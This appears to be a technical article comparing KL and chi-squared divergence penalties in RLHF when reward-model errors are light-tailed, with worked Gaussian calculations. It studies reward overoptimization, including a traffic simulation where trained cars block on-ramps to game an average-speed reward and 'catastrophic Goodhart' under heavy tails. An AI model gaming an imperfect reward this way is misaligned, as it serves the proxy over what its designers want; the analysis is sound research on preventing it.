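# What chi-squared regularization costs when reward errors are light-tailed

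## Optimizing an imperfect reward score under a divergence penalty

Chi-squared regularization keeps an AI model close to a starting point while it is trained to earn higher scores. Developers often improve a language model by scoring its responses automatically and shifting the model toward those that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known version of this approach, the scores come from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. These scores are always somewhat wrong, and a penalty on distance from the starting model limits the harm the errors can do. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the chi-squared divergence is a stricter alternative.

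Optimizing an imperfect reward can do a lot of harm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation whose designer wants short commutes but rewards self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles. With ordinary human drivers, high speed and short commutes go together. The trained cars, however, blocked the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps stood still.

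Some notation makes the problem exact. The *reference model* is the model before optimization; given a prompt, it produces each possible response with some probability. The *policy* is the model after optimization, with new probabilities for the same responses. Each response has a *true value* V, which is what the designer wants, and a *proxy score* U, which is what the optimizer has to work with. The difference between them is the *error* X:

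U = V + X

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this decomposition, and most of what follows builds on its theorems. Only differences in value matter, so we can set the average of V under the reference model to zero. The average of V under the new policy is then the *true gain*.

### Density ratios and two ways to penalize them

The *density ratio* w of a response is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference model. E₀[·] denotes an average under the reference model. Then E₀[w] = 1, because the new policy's probabilities sum to one, and the average of any quantity under the new policy is E₀[w × that quantity]. The true gain is E₀[wV].

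Both divergences measure how far w strays from 1:

KL divergence = E₀[w log w], which is the average of log w under the new policy, in units of nats

Chi-squared divergence = E₀[(w − 1)²]

Take a prompt with three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | True value V | Error X | Proxy score U | New probability | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
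| B | 0.4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.3 | 3 |

The KL divergence is 0.3 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 1 + 0.3 log 3, or about 0.18 nats. The chi-squared divergence is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0² + 0.1 × 2² = 0.48. C is no better than B but has a much higher proxy score. The average proxy score rises from 0 to 1.2 and the average true value from 0 to 0.4, so two thirds of the apparent improvement is error.

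The chi-squared divergence increases much more than the KL divergence when the favoured response is rare. Suppose C has a reference probability of 0.001, with B's adjusted so that the total is still 1, and the new policy again moves 0.2 of probability from A to C. Now w for C is 201. The KL divergence rises about fivefold, to 0.91 nats, while the chi-squared divergence rises more than eightyfold, to 40.

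The average of w under the new policy is called the *coverage coefficient* (C in formulas). It equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, so it is 1.48 for the policy in the table. Several papers define the chi-squared divergence as half the value used here, which doubles the penalty coefficient that corresponds to any given policy.

### Exponential tilting and linear reweighting

A regularized optimizer maximizes the average proxy score minus β times the divergence, where β is the *penalty coefficient*. A smaller β means stronger optimization.

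Consider raising w a little on a response with score U. The benefit is proportional to U. The cost is the slope of the penalty, which is β(log w + 1) for KL and 2β(w − 1) for chi-squared. At the optimum, benefit minus cost has to be the same for every response that keeps any probability, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would improve the objective. For KL this means that U − β log w is constant, and for chi-squared that U − 2βw is constant. Solving for w:

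KL: w = exp(U/β) / Z, where Z = E₀[exp(U/β)]

Chi-squared: w = (U − t) / 2β when U is above a threshold t, and w = 0 otherwise

The KL solution is *exponential tilting* and the chi-squared solution is *linear reweighting*. The threshold appears because the linear formula would give low-scoring responses negative probability, so the policy gives them zero instead. The requirement that w average 1 fixes t.

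Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give the second formula as the exact optimum (with β in place of 2β, since they halve the divergence). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, reach the same truncated line when a hard cap on the logarithm of the coverage coefficient replaces the penalty. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) extends the method beyond chi-squared to a broad family of divergences, and a cutoff can occur whenever the slope of the penalty stays finite as w falls to zero. The slope for KL contains log w, which goes to minus infinity, so exponential tilting never reduces a response's weight to exactly zero.

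*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves the KL result without calculus for a finite set of responses. Any policy's objective equals β log Z minus β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy. That divergence is never negative and is zero only for the tilted policy, so the tilted policy is the unique maximizer. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a similar argument for more general sets, on the condition that Z is finite. Z is always finite when there are finitely many responses or the scores have an upper limit, but it may be infinite when scores are unbounded, which causes much of the trouble with heavy tails.

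In the three-response example, the chi-squared optimum at β = 1.25 is exactly the policy in the table. At β = 0.5, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and at β = 0.25, C has all the probability. Over those three settings, the average score rises from 1.2 to 3 to 5, while the true gain rises from 0.4 to 1 and then stays at 1. With a KL penalty, the optimum at β = 1.25 moves much further toward C, giving it about 90 percent of the probability, and β has to be about 4 for the KL optimum to be near the policy in the table. The same β therefore restricts the policy by different amounts under the two penalties, so a fair comparison has to hold something else fixed.

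One way to compare the penalties is to match their average proxy scores. Suppose scores under the reference model follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and each penalty is tuned to raise the average score by one standard deviation. Exponential tilting then multiplies each response's probability by w = exp(z − ½), where z is the score in standard deviations above the reference mean. Linear reweighting uses w ≈ 1.46 × (z + 0.48) and gives zero probability to the lowest-scoring 32 percent of responses.

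| Proxy score, in standard deviations | w, exponential tilting | w, linear reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 13,360 | 15.3 |

Linear reweighting gives more weight to moderately good responses, up to about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and less to the best ones. The last row hardly matters if the scores really are Gaussian, because the reference model would produce a response that good less than once in 10²³ tries.

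If the proxy wrongly scores one response in 100,000 at ten standard deviations above the mean, exponential tilting at the same β turns that response into about 12 percent of the model's output, while linear reweighting turns it into about 0.015 percent. This difference is the case for chi-squared regularization. The worry is that linear reweighting also gives a response that deserves its score at three standard deviations less than half the weight it would get under exponential tilting.

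### What heavy tails do to a KL penalty

Whether such outliers matter depends on how quickly their probability falls as the score rises. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding u falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that its product with exp(au) goes to infinity as u grows, for every a > 0. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. Gaussian and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while power-law and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed. Zhang and colleagues grade tails by an exponent θ, with tail probabilities of at most 2 exp(−(u/K)^θ) for some scale K. The bound is Gaussian-like at θ = 2 and exponential at θ = 1, and it allows heavy tails when θ < 1.

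A language model with a finite context window has finitely many possible responses, so their scores have a maximum and, strictly speaking, no tail. In practice, what matters is whether a score is effectively heavy-tailed, which Kwa and colleagues take to mean that it reaches large enough values and that a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

Their Theorem 1 shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, any target mean score, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, there is a new distribution within the limit whose mean exceeds the target. The new distribution raises the probability of scoring above a high cutoff t to c/t and leaves everything else almost unchanged. The mean score rises by roughly c or more, since a fraction c/t of responses now score at least t. The KL divergence is about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the reference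 model's probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows.

For example, suppose a response from the reference model scores above t with probability t⁻³, a power law, and let c = 10. With a cutoff of 1,000, the reference model exceeds the cutoff once in a billion responses and the new policy once in a hundred, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. With a cutoff of a million, the new policy exceeds it once in 100,000 responses and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats, but the average score is still up by at least 10. Someone reading samples from this policy would have trouble telling it from the reference model.

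When the tail is light, moving a little probability past a distant cutoff t can't raise the average by c with a negligible KL divergence. If the tail falls like exp(−t), the required divergence approaches c nats as t increases, and if the tail is Gaussian, it grows with t. This is the intuition for Theorem 2. A bounded KL divergence bounds the average of a light-tailed quantity, and as the divergence goes to zero, the average returns to its value under the reference model.

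Corollary 1 shows that when V is light-tailed and U is heavy-tailed, the average proxy score can go to infinity as the KL divergence goes to zero, while the average true value ends up no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Another theorem extends the construction to models that write text one token at a time. None of these results requires V and X to be independent.

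This result shows what a KL penalty permits, but it doesn't predict what training will do. When the score is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum for training to converge to. Policies that match the reference model almost everywhere are only one of many families that reach very high values of the objective. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow, in which case true value might grow too. Still, the penalty fails at its intended purpose because it allows an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence.

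### What light tails guarantee

They prove in Theorem 4 that the true gain of the KL-optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero, provided that V and X are light-tailed and independent of each other, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution.

Since U = V + X, the exponential weight is the product exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the error factor exp(X/β) cancels out of the average of V. At a given β, the optimizer therefore gets as much true value from the flawed score as it would from a perfect one, although the error adds to the KL divergence. As β shrinks, the average of V moves toward the upper limit of V. Because V has no upper limit here, its average grows without bound.

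Dymetman's requirement that Z be finite must hold for every β as β approaches zero. An exponential tail is light by the definition above, but it violates this requirement once β is small enough. Kwa and colleagues omit the requirement from their theorem, whose limit, taken literally, holds only if the tails are thinner than every exponential, as Gaussian tails are.

Independence is the more fragile assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models appear to violate it. Their own example shows how little it takes. Let V be standard Gaussian. Let X be Gaussian with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. Yet nearly all the very high scores now come from mediocre responses with lucky errors, and as the KL penalty weakens the true gain levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues select responses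 by a cutoff on the score instead, and give the limit as 0. Working it through gives 1 there as well. Either way it is finite, which is their point.)

### The remedy and its price

Chi-squared regularization addresses the weakness of KL regularization behind Theorem 1. In the power-law example, moving the cutoff from 1,000 to a million lowers the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to about 100 million. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the difference by writing both divergences as averages over the new policy. In this form, the KL penalty on a response grows linearly with log w, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) propose the same remedy for a different reason in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They assume bounded rewards, so their argument does not involve heavy tails.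 They worry that a reward model learned from the reference model's responses may be badly wrong about responses the reference model rarely produces. The chi-squared divergence, unlike KL, limits how much of the reward model's average accuracy can be lost under a new policy. They also acknowledge that a stronger penalty may make the policy too conservative, and they answer this objection with worst-case guarantees.

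A worst-case guarantee for chi-squared regularization doesn't establish that it is the better choice when reward errors are light-tailed. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked mostly light-tailed. If the errors are also independent of true value, the KL-optimal policy can already increase true value without limit despite the flawed score, and the very high scores that linear reweighting discounts belong, on average, to better responses. Average score can't decide between the penalties, because exponential tilting attains the highest average score possible at its KL divergence, and linear reweighting attains the highest possible at its chi-squared divergence. The comparison must instead measure how much true value chi-squared regularization gives up when the errors are light-tailed.

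## Exact comparison when value and error are both Gaussian

We can calculate the loss exactly when the true value V and the error X are both Gaussian. Suppose V and X are independent and have mean zero under the reference model. Their sum U is then also Gaussian, with standard deviation s. The *signal share* h is the fraction of U's variance that comes from V, so V has variance hs² and X has variance (1 − h)s².

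### Why the proxy gain settles the true gain

Split V into hU and a remainder, V − hU. The covariance of V with U is hs², and so is the covariance of hU with U, so the remainder has zero covariance with U. For jointly Gaussian quantities, zero covariance means independence. Knowing U therefore gives no information about the remainder, which averages zero, and

E[V given U] = hU

If h is 0.6, a response that scores 2s above the reference average has a true value of 1.2s on average, and the other 0.8s is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) derive the same formula and call the effect *regressional Goodhart*. They show that the formula also holds approximately when V is Gaussian and the error has any continuous distribution confined to a narrow range.

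Exponential tilting and linear reweighting both compute w from U alone, so the true gain E₀[wV] equals E₀[w × hU]. This is h times the rise in the average proxy score, or *proxy gain*. If linear reweighting achieves 90 percent of the proxy gain of exponential tilting, it also achieves 90 percent of the true gain, whether h is 0.9 or 0.1. The signal share h changes the size of the true gain but not the percentage lost. Two policies with the same proxy gain therefore have the same true gain, so the penalties can differ only when something other than proxy gain is held equal.

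The formula E[V given U] = hU implies that expected true value always rises with the proxy score, but real reward models violate this. Gao and colleagues trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, the gold reward, and then optimized against the small ones. The gold reward rose at first and later fell. They concluded that real errors must either break the distributional assumptions or involve some other mechanism, and they suspect that reward models fail on responses unlike their training data. The Gaussian calculation therefore measures the loss from chi-squared regularization under the most benign errors its critics could hope for.

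### Exponential tilting and the square-root ceiling

Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(U/β) moves its centre and leaves its width alone. Under the tilted policy, U has mean s²/β and still has standard deviation s. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal width is the squared distance between their means divided by 2s², which here comes to s²/2β². Eliminating β gives

Proxy gain from tilting = s√(2 × KL)

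A budget of half a nat therefore raises the average score by one standard deviation, and doubling the gain takes four times the budget.

No other policy can achieve a larger proxy gain at the same KL divergence. As noted in the previous section, the average score minus β times the KL divergence is at most β log Z for any policy, and for Gaussian scores β log Z equals s²/(2β). The proxy gain is therefore at most β × KL + s²/(2β) for every positive β. This bound is tightest at β = s/√(2 × KL), where the two terms are equal and sum to s√(2 × KL). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use this argument for Gaussian rewards in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, and trace the square-root dependence to 2016 work by Daniel Russo and James Zou on selection bias in data analysis.

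The ceiling also applies to some scores that are not Gaussian. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, calls a score *sub-Gaussian* with variance σ² if the logarithm of the average of exp(λ(U − mean)) is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ, which means its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian. He proves that every policy's proxy gain on such a score is at most √(2σ² × KL), and he stresses that no better algorithm can exceed this bound. For a Gaussian score under exponential tilting, the gain equals the bound.

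The same ceiling applies to true value. V has standard deviation s√h, so no policy can have a true gain above s√h × √(2 × KL). Tilting by the proxy achieves hs√(2 × KL), which is √h times that limit. At a fixed KL divergence and h = 0.5, the reward model's errors therefore reduce the true gain by 29 percent, a larger reduction than the choice of penalty will turn out to cause. The factor √h is also the correlation between U and V. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with the true reward under the reference policy.

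*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) measures the damage from an imperfect score by comparing the policy tilted by an approximate reward with the policy tilted by the true one. When the two rewards are jointly Gaussian, the KL divergence between these policies is 1 − R² times the divergence between the reference model and the true-reward policy, where R² is the share of the true reward's variance that the approximation explains. The best approximation available from U is hU, for which R² = h. With h = 0.6, the divergence between the two tilted policies is therefore 40 percent of the divergence between the reference model and the true-reward policy. Replacing U by hU changes only the effective β, so it doesn't affect the comparison between penalties.

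### The gain from linear reweighting

From here on, scores are in units of s, so s = 1. Linear reweighting gives each response a density ratio of w = (U − t)₊ / E[(U − t)₊], where (U − t)₊ is U − t when positive and zero otherwise. The denominator makes w average 1. All expectations are under the reference model.

The new average score is E[U × (U − t)₊] divided by E[(U − t)₊]. The numerator simplifies, because the slope of the Gaussian density φ(u) is −u × φ(u). Integrating u(u − t)φ(u) by parts from t upward turns it into the integral of φ(u) over the same range, which is just the probability of exceeding t. So

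Proxy gain from linear reweighting = P(U above t) / E[(U − t)₊]

We can evaluate it using only the density and tail probability of the standard Gaussian, since E[(U − t)₊] = φ(t) − t × P(U above t). The coverage coefficient C also has a closed form. It equals E[(U − t)₊²] divided by the square of E[(U − t)₊], where E[(U − t)₊²] = (1 + t²) × P(U above t) − t × φ(t). The KL divergence usually needs numerical integration.

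Optimization is weak when the threshold t is far below zero. Nearly every response keeps some probability, and the weights approach the line w = 1 + εU, with a small slope ε = 1/|t|. Exponential tilting with β = 1/ε has weights of 1 + εU plus terms of order ε² and smaller, so the two policies are the same to first order. Both gain ε, at a KL divergence of about ε²/2 and a chi-squared divergence of about ε².

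Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) prove in *Steered Not Stirred* that the true gain from an exponential tilt is exactly the covariance of the true reward with w. The same identity holds for any reweighting, since w averages 1. It helps explain why only the linear part of the weights matters here. For a Gaussian score, the ε² term in the exponential weights is proportional to U² − 1, which by symmetry has zero covariance with U, so the penalties' gains differ only in terms of order ε³ and higher.

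To the next order in ε, the KL divergence of linear reweighting is about ε²/2 + ε⁴/4. At the same KL divergence, tilting achieves a gain of about ε(1 + ε²/4), so linear reweighting loses a fraction of that gain equal to about ε²/4, or half the KL divergence in nats. At 0.02 nats, the loss is 1 percent. In this setting, the choice of penalty makes almost no difference if the developer barely moves the model.

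### A threshold at the average score

When t = 0, linear reweighting removes every response that scores below average and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. Half of the responses exceed the threshold, and E[U₊] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, so the gain is 0.5/E[U₊] = √(π/2) ≈ 1.253.

Since w = √(2π) × U for positive scores, the coverage coefficient is 2π × E[U₊²] = 2π × 0.5 = π. The chi-squared divergence is π − 1, or about 2.14.

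The KL divergence is the average of log w under the new policy. The score's new density is u × exp(−u²/2) for positive u, so U²/2 follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The logarithm of U²/2 averages −0.577 (minus Euler's constant), so log U averages (0.693 − 0.577)/2 = 0.058. Adding log √(2π) = 0.919 gives a KL divergence of 0.977 nats.

With the same 0.977 nats, exponential tilting gains √(2 × 0.977) = 1.398. Linear reweighting gains 1.253, 10 percent less than the available value. Tilting would need only π/4 = 0.785 nats to gain 1.253.

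The comparison reverses at equal chi-squared divergence, where linear reweighting gains more than tilting. The chi-squared divergence of a tilted Gaussian is exp(m²) − 1, where m is its proxy gain, so a tilted policy with coverage coefficient C gains √(ln C). At C = π, tilting gains √(ln π) = 1.070, while linear reweighting gains 1.253, or 17 percent more. To match that gain, tilting would need a chi-squared divergence of 3.81 instead of 2.14.

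These comparisons use the same reward, errors and two families of policies, and differ only in how they measure divergence. Each policy is optimal for its own divergence, so it necessarily does better by that measure. Which penalty yields more value per unit of divergence therefore depends on the divergence chosen.

A loss of about 10 percent is similar to what developers have long accepted with best-of-n sampling, a more familiar method that draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. Mroueh gives its KL divergence as at most log n − (n − 1)/n and its chi-squared divergence as at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), and both are exact for continuous scores like these. The best of six Gaussian draws averages 1.267, with a KL divergence of 0.958 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 2.27. All three numbers are close to those for linear reweighting with t = 0. At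 equal KL divergence, best-of-six loses about 8 percent relative to exponential tilting.

### Stronger optimization

Raising t makes the policy more selective. The following table gives gains in standard deviations of the proxy score.

| Threshold t | Reference responses kept | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Gain, linear reweighting | Gain, tilting at equal KL | Gain, tilting at equal chi-squared |
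|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.777 | 0.864 | 0.703 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.98 | 2.14 | 1.253 | 1.398 | 1.070 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.18 | 9.85 | 1.904 | 2.088 | 1.544 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 7.00 | 1,392 | 3.532 | 3.741 | 2.691 |

At equal KL divergence, linear reweighting loses about 10 percent in the first two rows, 9 percent at t = 1 and 6 percent at t = 3. The loss peaks at just under 11 percent, near 0.7 nats. At equal chi-squared divergence, the advantage of linear reweighting keeps growing, from 10 percent in the first row to 31 percent in the last.

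When t is large, the Gaussian density just above t falls off almost like exp(−t × (U − t)). The new policy weights that density by U − t, so U exceeds t by about 2/t on average, and the proxy gain is about t + 2/t. The KL divergence is about t²/2 + ln t + 1.34. At the same KL divergence, tilting gains about t + (ln t + 1.34)/t. The relative loss is therefore about (ln t − 0.66)/t², which goes to zero slowly. At t = 10, where the KL divergence is about 54 nats, the loss is still 1.6 percent.

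The loss fades because cutting off the distribution at t and moving its centre to t both require about t²/2 nats, and the remaining terms are comparatively small at high t. Under chi-squared, however, cutting off at t gives a coverage coefficient of roughly exp(t²/2), apart from slowly growing factors, while moving the centre to t gives exp(t²). For a given large C, linear reweighting therefore gains about √(2 ln C) and tilting gains exactly √(ln C), so the advantage of linear reweighting approaches a factor of √2, or 41 percent.

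No policy with coverage coefficient C can gain more than √(2 ln C). This follows from Mroueh's bound and a standard property listed by Zhang and colleagues, that the KL divergence never exceeds ln C. Linear reweighting approaches this limit as optimization gets stronger, while tilting stays 29 percent below it.

Published experiments mostly fall within the table's range. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and Aouad and colleagues with up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. Over that range, from a third of a nat upward, the Gaussian loss at equal KL divergence is roughly 5 to 11 percent.

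Aouad and colleagues also provide some evidence that the Gaussian model describes real optimization. They treat the choice of a response as selection among independent Gaussian rewards, guided by M pairwise comparisons. In this model the true gain can't exceed σ√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term gives the KL ceiling from above. The second limits the gain when there are few comparisons, however far the policy moves.

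To test this, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of responses and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. The highest gold reward they could reach grew like the square root of log M for both best-of-n and exponential tilting, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, log M fitted slightly better. These results support the Gaussian model only indirectly, because the fit concerns the amount of data rather than the KL divergence and they did not test linear reweighting.

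The data ceiling matters for the limits above. If one response in a thousand is relevant to a prompt, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of at most 6.4 nats. Where the loss at equal KL divergence fades away, extra KL divergence may therefore add no true value under either penalty.

### Which yardstick measures a real cost

The ranking depends on the divergence, so a developer needs a reason to care about one divergence rather than the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty relative to a reference policy, but convention is a weak reason to prefer KL. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the main reason given for using KL in that study is that earlier work had used it.

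Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different optimization methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. A policy can also increase its KL divergence a lot by changing in ways that don't affect the reward. They found the two methods more alike at equal proxy scores. In the Gaussian model, the two methods by construction achieve the same average true value at equal proxy scores.

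A larger divergence reduces the effective sample size when a system draws responses from the reference model and reweights them by w, as Aouad and colleagues do to approximate the tilted policy. By a standard approximation, N weighted samples give about as much information as N/C unweighted ones. For a gain of 1.253, C is 3.1 under linear reweighting and 4.8 under tilting, a modest difference. For a gain of 3.532, C is about 1,400 under linear reweighting and 262,000 under tilting.

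The second comparison exaggerates the practical difference. Most of the tilted policy's coverage coefficient C comes from scores around 7 standard deviations, twice the policy's average score. Responses scoring above 6.06 contribute 84 percent of C but make up only 0.6 percent of the policy's output, and leaving them out would reduce the average score by less than 0.02. When the scores are Gaussian, the chi-squared divergence therefore penalizes tilting heavily for responses that hardly affect the average score. That penalty is worthwhile if the reward model fails on those responses, because even one badly overrated response can then dominate the tilted policy.

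The number of samples also limits the gain under both penalties, and neither divergence measures this limit. A system that outputs one of n reference samples can't have a higher average score than best-of-n, so a gain of 1.253 takes at least six samples and a gain of 1.398 takes at least eight. A trained policy does benefit from tilting's advantage at equal KL divergence, but a system that samples at run time needs extra draws to get it.

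A second possible reason to limit divergence is that doing so limits the damage from error. The average error under the new policy is the covariance of X with w, which is at most the standard deviation of X times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This bound requires only that X have finite variance. Applying Mroueh's argument to X gives the corresponding KL bound, which has 2 × KL in place of the chi-squared divergence but requires X to be sub-Gaussian.

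Gaussian errors meet that requirement. When t = 0 and h = 0.5, the actual average error under linear reweighting is 0.63. The KL bound on it is 0.99 and the chi-squared bound is 1.03, so the KL bound is slightly tighter even for the policy designed around the chi-squared divergence. For the tilted policy with the same KL divergence, the KL bound is again 0.99, while the chi-squared bound is 1.74. The chi-squared divergence is useful as an error bound because the developer doesn't have to know that errors are Gaussian, but it adds no useful protection here if the developer does know.

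Developers also penalize divergence to preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure. An ability that is independent of U keeps its average level under any reweighting by score, so neither penalty harms it. If the ability is jointly Gaussian with U, its average changes in proportion to the proxy gain, so the two penalties again have the same effect at a given gain. They can differ when the ability's average depends nonlinearly on the score.

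For an ability scored between 0 and 1, the largest possible loss is the *total variation distance*, which is the probability that the new policy moves from some responses to others. At t = 0, linear reweighting moves 58 percent of the probability. Tilting moves 52 percent at the same KL divergence and 47 percent at the same gain. The difference arises mainly because linear reweighting discards every response that scores below average, along with any useful behaviour that occurs only in those responses. Tilting with the same KL divergence still leaves 8 percent of the output below average, down from 50 percent.

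Mroueh uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2), to derive a ceiling for bounded scores. The inequality also gives KL some meaning of its own, because it limits how much ability a policy can lose. But at 0.977 nats the bound allows up to 70 percent of the probability to move, so it is too loose to rank the two policies.

When errors are Gaussian, the main advantage of linear reweighting is that sampling takes less compute. Tilting yields somewhat more value for the same KL divergence and moves less probability. A developer who trains a policy and trusts the Gaussian model would choose tilting and gain up to 11 percent more value. That figure assumes that true value is also Gaussian. If true value had a longer tail, the best responses would be worth more.

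### Why equal coefficients mislead

Comparing the two penalties at the same β isn't informative, because equal coefficients restrict the two policies by different amounts, as in the three-response example. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) gives the general reason. The optimal density ratio is obtained by shifting and scaling the score, then applying the inverse function of the penalty's derivative. Raising w on a response from 1 to 100 increases the marginal KL penalty by 4.6β and the marginal chi-squared penalty by 198β.

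With Gaussian scores and s = 1, tilting gains 1/β. For linear reweighting, w = (U − t)/2β above the threshold, so β is half of E[(U − t)₊]. As β shrinks, t must rise to make the Gaussian tail correspondingly small. The tail falls roughly like exp(−t²/2), so t grows like √(2 ln(1/β)), and the gain grows at the same rate.

| β | Gain, tilting | KL divergence of tilting, in nats | Gain, linear reweighting |
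|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 1.56 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5,000 | 2.41 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 3.10 |

The logarithmic formula is accurate only for extremely small β. At β = 0.001 it gives 3.72, while the exact gain is 3.10. The lower rows for tilting are also impossible for a real language model. It has no responses that score hundreds of standard deviations above its average, and the Gaussian description would fail long before that point.

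The worked example at t = 0 corresponds to β = 0.2 for linear reweighting, which gains 1.253 and uses 0.98 nats. With the same coefficient, tilting gains 5.01 but uses 12.6 nats. A reader who compared the two at equal β could conclude that chi-squared regularization loses three quarters of the achievable value. With a real reward model whose errors grow far from the reference model, the same experiment could make tilting look too aggressive. In both cases, most of the difference would come from the strength of optimization, not the shape of the weights.

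No fixed conversion factor between the coefficients solves the problem. To match KL divergences, the β for tilting must be twice as large as the β for linear reweighting under weak optimization, 3.6 times as large at t = 0, and about 1,400 times as large at t = 3. Researchers therefore have to tune each penalty separately and report the whole curve of true value against a measured quantity.

The slow growth in the last column has a practical advantage, because it makes the gain less sensitive to the choice of β. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the gain from linear reweighting by about half, while the gain from tilting grows tenfold. Laidlaw and colleagues report that chi-squared regularization also tended to be less sensitive to the coefficient in their experiments. The Gaussian calculation shows how this can happen even when the reward is light-tailed.

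## Exact comparison when true value has a longer tail than the error

The loss of at most 11 percent at equal KL divergence depends on true value being Gaussian. Suppose a few responses are far better than a Gaussian distribution would predict, while the errors stay Gaussian and independent of value. A very high score then usually comes from an exceptionally good response rather than a large error, so a penalty that limits how much the policy favors the highest-scoring responses loses more true value.

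### Tweedie's formula

Let X be Gaussian with variance σ_X² and let V have any distribution. Write f_U for the density of the score U under the reference model. A score of u arises when the true value is v and the error is u − v, so f_U(u) is the error density at u − v, averaged over all v. The slope of a Gaussian density at x is −x/σ_X² times the density itself. Differentiating f_U(u) therefore puts a factor of (v − u)/σ_X² inside the average. Dividing by f_U(u) turns the result into an average over the responses that score u:

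(log f_U)′(u) = (E[V given U = u] − u) / σ_X²

Rearranging gives

E[V given U = u] = u + σ_X² × (log f_U)′(u)

This is *Tweedie's formula*. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) traces it to a 1956 report by Robbins and studies it as a correction for selection bias, the tendency of the largest of many estimates to be too large. The formula does not include the distribution of V. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how geneticists use this property to correct their strongest apparent effects without knowing how true effects are distributed. A developer who knew the error variance could do the same with reward scores. But the formula assumes Gaussian, independent errors. If a long tail in U came from the errors, the formula would still treat the top scores as genuine.

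Far above the average, the density of U is falling, so its log has a negative slope and the formula lowers high scores, by more where the slope is steeper. In the table below, a Pareto tail of index α means that the probability of exceeding v falls like v^(−α). The last column uses σ_X² = 1, variance 1 for the Gaussian V, λ = 1 and α = 3.

| Upper tail of true value | Slope of log f_U at a high score u | Expected true value | At u = 10 |
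|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −u/s² | hu | 5 |
| Exponential, rate λ | −λ | u − σ_X²λ | 9 |
| Pareto, index α | about −(α + 1)/u | about u − σ_X²(α + 1)/u | 9.6 |

When true value has a Gaussian tail, its expected value at a high score is below the score by a fixed fraction. With an exponential tail the gap is a fixed amount, and with a Pareto tail it shrinks to zero as the score rises, so in both cases the highest scores consist almost entirely of true value. *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (Kulkarni, DasGupta and Vidakovic, 2026) proves the Pareto result for any sufficiently smooth power-law tail and contrasts it with the constant gap under a two-sided exponential distribution.

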